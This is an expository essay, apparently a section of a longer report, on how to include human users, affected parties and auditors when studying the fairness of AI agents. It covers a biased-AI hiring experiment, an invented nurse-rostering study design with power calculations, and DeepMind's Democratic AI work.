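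The distinction also matters for how to improve oversight. If Beth holds back objections because her manager complains about delays, a course on recognising discrimination won't help much, but a change in how the manager treats objections might. An auditor who objects to half of the fair decisions and half of the unfair ones has a sensitivity of zero. Encouraging her to object more often would raise her hit rate and her false-alarm rate equally.

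A person's beliefs can also affect her threshold. *Learning to detect sexism*, which applies the theory to judgements about sexism, notes that people who believe more strongly in meritocracy are less likely to perceive prejudice. It also explains how to learn more from each answer. If people rate an event from 1 (definitely not sexist) to 5 (definitely sexist), researchers can calculate hits and false alarms at four thresholds instead of one.

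### Whose standard, and how much evidence?

Checks for unfairness are harder to score than checks for inaccuracy. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, which shows whether the prediction was right. With unfairness, as Langer and colleagues point out, researchers first have to choose a standard. An auditor who objects to unequal interview rates for men and women scores a hit if the standard is demographic parity, but the same objection may be a false alarm if the standard is that similar CVs get similar treatment. An auditor with perfect sensitivity could therefore enforce a standard that the applicants reject, so researchers who study auditors still need to ask the people affected.

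Auditors also need to see enough decisions. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the agents shortlist 18 men and 12 women. If gender played no part, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in three. But if the agents shortlisted 180 men and 120 women across ten such jobs, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. A lawyer who sees one shortlist at a time may miss a bias that is obvious in the combined records.

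A low hit rate may therefore reflect how the company presents the information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces and too little time among the obstacles to detection, along with gaps in attention, motivation and training.

The third-party punishment game removes this difficulty because the onlooker knows exactly how the dictator divided the points. The game can measure how willing people or agents are to object to an unequal split they can see, but not whether they would find an unfair decision among 300 applications.

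### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay from a loan that had tripled in value.

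The researchers used the results to train AI systems that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly. The "fair" AI didn't use either characteristic.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

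The professionals followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. If an override counts as an objection, they objected to both about 45 per cent of the time, which gives a sensitivity of zero. This applies the theory only roughly, because people overrode recommendations for many reasons and not every recommendation from the generic AI was unfair.

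The professionals' choices still moved towards the generic AI's preferences. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, they discriminated against Italians. Italian professionals did this too, although they had not done so on their own.

The effect of the generic AI on women is less certain. The conference paper reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The main analysis in the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), finds only that the bias against men shrank. The report finds a reversal among male professionals but a less pronounced effect among women. It also finds that the AI's grades for nationality clearly influenced choices, while its grades for gender did so only marginally.

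Asking the professionals would not have revealed any of this. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had explained the difference. How much they said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. A company would learn little about how carefully its overseers check recommendations if it only asked them.

### Would better auditors do better?

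The experiment is strong evidence that having a person in the loop does not always stop discrimination, but it is weaker evidence about trained auditors. The professionals were choosing applicants, not looking for discrimination, and nobody paid them to be fair. They also saw one pair at a time, and a single choice between a man and a woman rarely shows whether gender mattered.

The bankers also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI. Those who used it got back an average of 110 points for each loan of 100, and they would have got 120 by always following its advice. This advantage may be overstated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the AI on. But an overseer whose employer wants accurate predictions could face the same conflict between accuracy and fairness.

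Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that reluctance to object was part of the problem. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and overseers have little chance of improving without that feedback.

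Warnings may help in some situations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people adopt less of an AI's bias if they know it can make mistakes. But the professionals with the generic AI, who received a warning about discrimination rather than error, followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI's.

People deferred more to the AI in another experiment. According to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade magazine HCAMag, researchers including Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington asked people to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names and membership of student societies indicated their race. When the AI's suggestions were racially biased, people's choices tended to be biased in the same way. Following the AI may have seemed harmless because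 these candidates were equally good. People did not reliably correct the AI's bias in either experiment.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment included affected parties, since the applicants earned more if a professional chose them. However, the interviews and workshops that followed were with professionals, experts and policymakers. The researchers did not ask the applicants whether they minded the use of nationality, or whether 12 quick choices between pairs seemed a fair way to hire.

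### Poor oversight and the case for studying people

The evidence that people are poor overseers counts against treating human review as a safeguard in itself. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre unit that ran the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

Researchers could only discover how these AIs affected hiring decisions by studying the people who used them. German professionals who used the fair AI still favoured Germans. A test of that AI on its own would have shown that it ignored nationality, and a company might have expected its hiring to become neutral between Germans and Italians. Testing the generic AI on its own would have shown that it favoured Germans, but not how much of this preference would remain when people overrode nearly half of its strongest recommendations.

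A company might respond by giving the auditor's job to another agent. Software can compare shortlists from ten jobs instantly, and the risk of annoying a manager doesn't affect what it reports. It may well be better than a person at detecting differences between groups. But if a person still decides what to do about the warning, researchers need to test whether she acts on it, since the professionals in the experiment had a warning too.

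Even if the company leaves every decision to agents and no longer needs to know how well its staff oversee them, it still needs to know whether applicants accept its criteria, understand its reasons and can get a mistake corrected.

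## How to build people into a study

In an invented example, a hospital ward has 20 nurses and needs two on duty each night. That makes 60 night shifts in a 30-day month, or three per nurse. Twelve nurses use AI agents that bargain over the monthly roster for them, and the other eight have chosen not to. A staff representative checks the finished roster for unfairness.

Suppose the agents agree on a roster that gives each of their users two night shifts. The other 36 shifts go to the eight colleagues, who work an average of 4.5 nights each, more than twice as many. An agent-only study that measured equality among the 12 bargaining parties would give this roster a perfect score of 1, because its data would not include the eight colleagues.

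The nurses with agents are users, their eight colleagues and the patients are affected parties, and the staff representative is the auditor. Researchers who include them in a study need to decide what each person can do and what to measure.

| Role | Decides | Sees | Can change | Is asked | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse with an agent | What to tell the agent; whether to approve its deal | The proposed roster and the agents' messages | Her instructions, until the roster is final | Whether the result and the bargaining were fair | Night shifts; important requests granted; ratings |
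| Colleague without an agent | Whether to accept a swap; whether to appeal | The roster and the reason for any refusal | Her own shifts, through a swap or an appeal | The same, and whether she felt pressed to agree | Night shifts compared with users'; appeals made and upheld; ratings |
| Patient | Whether to complain | Who is on duty and how the ward plans shifts | Nothing directly, but a complaint leads to a review | Whether care at night was adequate; whether the planning seems fair | Complaints; ratings; experienced nurses per night |
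| Staff representative | Which rosters to send back | Several months of rosters, with totals for each nurse | Any roster, before it takes effect | What looked wrong, and how sure she is | Planted unfair rosters caught; fair rosters sent back |

The study needs shift counts as well as nurses' ratings, because ratings alone may not reveal a bad outcome. Employees in Anthropic's office market were about equally satisfied with good and bad deals. A nurse who sees only her own shifts also can't judge how fairly the ward divides night shifts, so the researchers could ask her to rate the division once before and once after showing her everyone's totals.

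The work could run in five stages, from interviews to a pilot on real wards. For each stage, the researchers should decide in advance what result would make them stop or change course.

### Agreeing on a criterion

Researchers first have to decide whose fairness they are studying and what would count as unfair, as Allmendinger and colleagues also demand. Agent-only studies of rosters tend to assume an answer. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on LLM planning, includes a one-week roster for 38 nurses. The planner has to fill every shift and then "optimize workload fairness and soft preferences". A typical request, "Nurse N010 requests D2 off if possible", gives no reason, so the planner can't tell a doctor's appointment from a haircut.

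Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three nurses and then surveyed 51 healthcare workers, nearly all of them in Germany, for *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*. When asked what fairness in shift scheduling meant to them, 25 mentioned only equality, 11 only need and 11 both.

Each of the 51 workers then judged 18 short descriptions of two colleagues who wanted the same day off. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated decisions 5.06 on average if they favoured the person with the greater need, 4.57 if they evened out free time and 4.11 if they rewarded past commitment. A researcher who had asked only the general question would have picked a formula that these workers found less fair in specific conflicts.

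The workers also gave higher ratings when the two colleagues decided together (4.84) than when the scheduling system decided (4.33). This evidence is weaker because each person rated only one kind of decision. Given the standard errors Uhde and colleagues report, the margin of error is about 0.55 points either way, slightly more than the 0.51-point difference.

A criterion based on need also has problems. One nurse in the interviews didn't want to tell everybody why she wanted to swap a shift. Another resented colleagues who assumed she could work 12 or 13 days in a row because she was young and had no family obligations. The agents on the ward would therefore have to handle private reasons discreetly, and they might overlook nurses whose needs are less obvious.

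If nurses and patients want different criteria, the researchers can measure each separately. But if most of the eight colleagues object to any bargaining over night shifts, better agents won't help, and the hospital should consider another procedure, such as taking turns.

### Screening with agents alone

The researchers can now use agents to test many models, instructions and bargaining rules at little cost. Simulated participants can temporarily fill the human roles, as long as nobody mistakes their answers for the nurses'.

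*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably agents can represent people in healthcare. In the first experiment, three agents with different roles in an outpatient clinic rated the importance of patients' waiting time, staff idle time and overtime. The roles led to different ratings. Discussion between the agents could erase or reverse these differences, while simply averaging the scores preserved them.

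In the second experiment, agents with the perspectives of patients, physicians and managers chose between two ways of running an emergency department. Their choices depended largely on which option came first in the prompt. Once the order was known, waiting times and opening hours helped to predict the choices in only two of the six combinations of model and role that the researchers tested.

These checks are useful because they need no human data, but a perfectly consistent agent could still misrepresent real patients or physicians. Boresta and colleagues did not compare the agents with either group.

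On the ward, the researchers could swap the order of two proposed rosters and see whether the agents still chose the same one. If the choice changed, the researchers should fix the problem before involving anyone else. They should also choose their settings before seeing the main results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows that a few defensible choices can greatly change how well simulated answers match people's.

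If every model pushes night shifts onto the nurses without agents, the hospital doesn't need a survey to know that it needs to change the bargaining rules. A setting that does well still needs to be tested with people.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand subjects

Researchers can run 1,000 negotiations overnight and analyse them as if they came from 1,000 participants. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this kind of mistake "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

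Separate runs can be independent samples of what one model does with one prompt. But they all come from the same parameters and the same training, so treating them like different people makes the results look too precise, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out. How much they reveal about LLMs in general depends on the intraclass correlation ρ. Here, this is the share of all variation that lies between models and not between runs of the same model. For m runs of one model, the equivalent number of independent observations is

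m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, then 1,000 runs of one model are worth 1,000 / (1 + 99.9), or about 10 independent observations, and a million runs would also be worth only about 10. Ten runs on each of 20 unrelated models, 200 in total, would be worth about 105. The true ρ may well be higher than 0.1 for questions of fairness, given that average ultimatum offers ranged from 7.5 to 67.9 per cent across Araujo and Uhlig's six models.

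The correct unit depends on the question. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), it is the model when researchers compare models, and the prompt condition when they compare prompts for one model. If the hospital has already chosen a model and a prompt, 1,000 runs are a good way to estimate how often that system produces a bad roster from the same set of requests, but they can't show how often nurses would reject the roster.

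Ignoring the correlation between repeated answers can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses* re-examines a paper from the medical journal *JAMA* and finds that this omission led to misleading claims of statistical significance.

### Checking an automatic measure against people

Researchers can't read thousands of negotiations, so they need an automatic score, and they need to know whether it reflects what people think. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several such scores on debates between LLM agents about city planning and politics.

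One of their scores measures whether an agent dominates. They estimate each agent's share of influence, pₐ, from how often the others move towards its previous position. For A agents, the score is

asymmetry = 1 − H / log A, where H = −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

The score is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it. If three nurses' agents had 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of the influence, the score would be 0.42.

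To check that each score measured the right thing, Pitre and colleagues spoiled some debates. When they made one agent dominate, the score for evenly shared influence worsened by 83 per cent, while the three other process scores worsened by 26 to 34 per cent.

They then showed people 60 pairs of transcripts on each subject, without revealing the models or the scores. Three annotators judged which debate in each pair was better, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the debate they chose also scored better on each measure.

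| Measure | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Four process scores combined | 70–75% |
| Rating by an LLM | 56–63% |
| Whether the agents reached consensus | 51–57% |
| Chance | 50% |

In these debates, agreement between agents predicted people's judgement barely better than chance, so a hospital that judges its agents by how often they reach a deal could be misled.

The results for the process scores are promising but probably too favourable. Pitre and colleagues asked the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, the same qualities the scores measure. With 60 pairs, an agreement rate of 70 per cent also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly warns about judging LLMs against small human samples.

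The annotators also had nothing at stake. On the ward, researchers should have the nurses themselves compare the negotiations, and ask them which was fairer before suggesting any criteria. If a score matched the judgements of nurses with agents but not those of their colleagues without agents, it could not represent both groups.

### Crossing people and AI

In the third stage, some nurses bargain with another nurse and others with an AI. Pairs of AI agents also bargain under the same rules, so the researchers can compare the results with those of the screening. Half the nurses learn whether the other side is a person or an AI, while the rest learn only that it could be either. Suppose the nurses' average fairness ratings, out of 7, are as follows.

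| Other side | Nurses who know | Nurses who don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| AI | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Among nurses who don't know whether the bargainer is an AI or a person, the AI scores 0.2 points lower than a person, which reflects how it bargains. Among those who know, it scores 0.6 points lower. The additional 0.4 points is the effect of knowing.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.4 points is 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect where there is none, and want 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. The corresponding values on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

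n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 392 people

The factor of 2 reflects the random error in two averages. A difference between two differences contains the error of four averages, so each of the four cells needs about

n = 4 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 784 people

The study needs 3,136 people in total, four times as many as the simple comparison. If knowing made a difference of only 0.2 points (0.1 standard deviations), each cell alone would need 3,136 people. Simulated participants are a poor substitute here because Cui and colleagues' models reproduced interactions like this one less often than simple effects.

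The researchers could recruit fewer people by having every nurse bargain with both a person and an AI. But the side-by-side comparison might exaggerate the difference, as it may have in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues.

If nurses reject swaps from an AI that they would accept from a colleague, the hospital could have the agents suggest swaps and let the nurses decide. If people's results differ from the agent-only results by less than a margin chosen in advance, the researchers can rely more on agents for similar questions about this system. A difference that isn't statistically significant would not justify this, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

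### Adding the roles and trying the system on a ward

The fourth stage includes everyone from the table of roles but uses rosters for an imaginary month, so nobody has to work an extra night. The researchers could give each staff representative 40 rosters, after altering ten of them to overload the nurses without agents. They would then count both the altered rosters and the fair ones that each representative sends back, as signal detection theory requires.

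If most representatives miss most of the altered rosters, the hospital can't rely on the representatives as a safeguard, and the researchers should test whether a clearer display helps. If the nurses without agents still have far more night shifts after appealing, the bargaining rules need to change before the hospital uses them for a real roster.

The last stage is a pilot on a few wards. The agents can't override minimum staffing or a limit on each nurse's night shifts, and a manager can restore the old way of planning at any time. The hospital might end the pilot if nurses without agents averaged one more night shift than nurses with them for two months in a row, or if staffing fell below the minimum on any night.

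Such a pilot can reveal serious problems but not small effects. Nurses on a ward share a roster, so the researchers have to assign whole wards to the old or the new system. If each ward has 20 nurses and ratings within a ward have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Instead of 392 nurses in each group, the researchers would need about 1,137, or 57 wards with agents and 57 without.

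### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues worked in stages of this kind at the AI company DeepMind. In their game, four players received coins in each of ten rounds and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a referee divided it among the players. One player received 10 coins every round, while the other three received equal amounts of no more than 10 coins each.

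The researchers first collected data from human players and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then trained an AI referee to win the votes of these virtual players. Next, new people played one game under the AI's rule and another under a rival rule, without knowing which was which, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. The researchers fed the new data back into the virtual players and repeated the process.

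| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
| Shares depend on coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained without human data | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 62.4% |

This study is especially relevant because it includes a rule trained without human data. The researchers produced this rule in the same way, except that the virtual players maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, the rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 421 of 736 people preferred the rule based on human data. When all players started with equal amounts, the two rules were about equally popular.

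Human data therefore improved the result only where the players' positions were unequal. LLM agents learn from human writing and might do better than purely self-interested virtual players, so the experiment doesn't show that every agent-only design would fail in the same way.

In the study by Koster and colleagues, the four players in a group had experienced the same game, so their votes were not independent. The researchers used a statistical test that accounted for this.

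A vote is only an indirect measure of fairness. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much the rule paid her relative to her starting coins. As Koster and colleagues acknowledge, a majority can also vote for a rule that harms a minority. On the invented ward, the 12 nurses with agents could outvote their colleagues and keep the roster that gives them only two nights each.

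The team's follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), involved 4,952 people. An AI manager gave four players resources from a common pool. Each player decided how much to return, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. Virtual players trained on human games predicted new players' total earnings and inequality very well, even under a rule absent from their training. This is strong evidence that simulation can work if the virtual players are first trained on data from people playing the same game.

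The researchers also used what the AI manager had learned to write a simpler rule, which rewarded players roughly in proportion to what they had returned but shared more equally when the pool was nearly full. A retrained AI manager produced higher total earnings than this rule but also more inequality. The players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again.

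The virtual players could not have predicted that preference, because they simulated only what people returned to the pool. Part of the preference may have come from the instructions, since the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but deliberately told players much less about the AI manager's strategy.

### Cost, consent and harm

Paying participants is expensive. Those in the follow-up earned about £15 an hour. At that rate, half an hour from each of the 3,136 people in the crossed experiment would cost about £23,500, and nurses would probably cost more. Many research groups can't afford this, so requiring people in every study would prevent some useful work. Screening with agents first at least avoids spending money on settings with obvious faults.

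The people who are easiest to recruit may also differ from the people the system affects. DeepMind's participants came from crowdsourcing sites and lived in Britain or the United States. Uhde and colleagues recruited partly through social media and included only fluent German speakers. On the ward, nurses who mostly work nights may be the hardest to reach, so the researchers should pay them for their time, schedule sessions around their shifts and report who declined.

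Consent is difficult when an employer runs the study, because a nurse may not feel free to refuse. The eight colleagues can refuse to use an agent, but other nurses' agents will still affect their shifts. The pilot therefore needs the agreement of the whole ward and approval from an independent ethics committee. A committee within DeepMind approved both of the company's studies, though outside academics staffed and chaired it.

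The crossed experiment also hides from some nurses whether they are dealing with an AI. The researchers can limit the deception by telling everyone beforehand that this may happen and revealing the truth afterwards, but nurses who have been warned may react differently from people who never suspected an AI. Concealment would be much harder to justify in the pilot, where the result determines when people work.

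The pilot could do harm, since extra night shifts leave nurses less time for sleep and family, and tired nurses may make mistakes with patients. The limit on night shifts reduces this risk but also keeps the researchers from learning how badly the agents would behave without it.

### When to leave people out

An agent-only study is better for testing worst cases. Researchers can instruct agents to exploit every colleague who has no agent, or remove the limit on night shifts. They can also give agents invented diagnoses and count how often the agents reveal them to one another. Using nurses' real medical reasons would put their privacy at risk and add little.

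Agents are also enough when people's opinions would not change the decision. If the law requires a minimum rest period between shifts, software can check thousands of rosters for violations, and the hospital has to correct them even if the nurses don't mind.

A very small human experiment may be worse than none. With 15 nurses in each of two groups, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, five times the size discussed above. They might miss a smaller difference and wrongly conclude that nurses don't care whether an AI plans their shifts. Researchers who can recruit only 30 nurses would do better to interview them about what a fair roster is, and compare bargaining rules using only AI agents for now.
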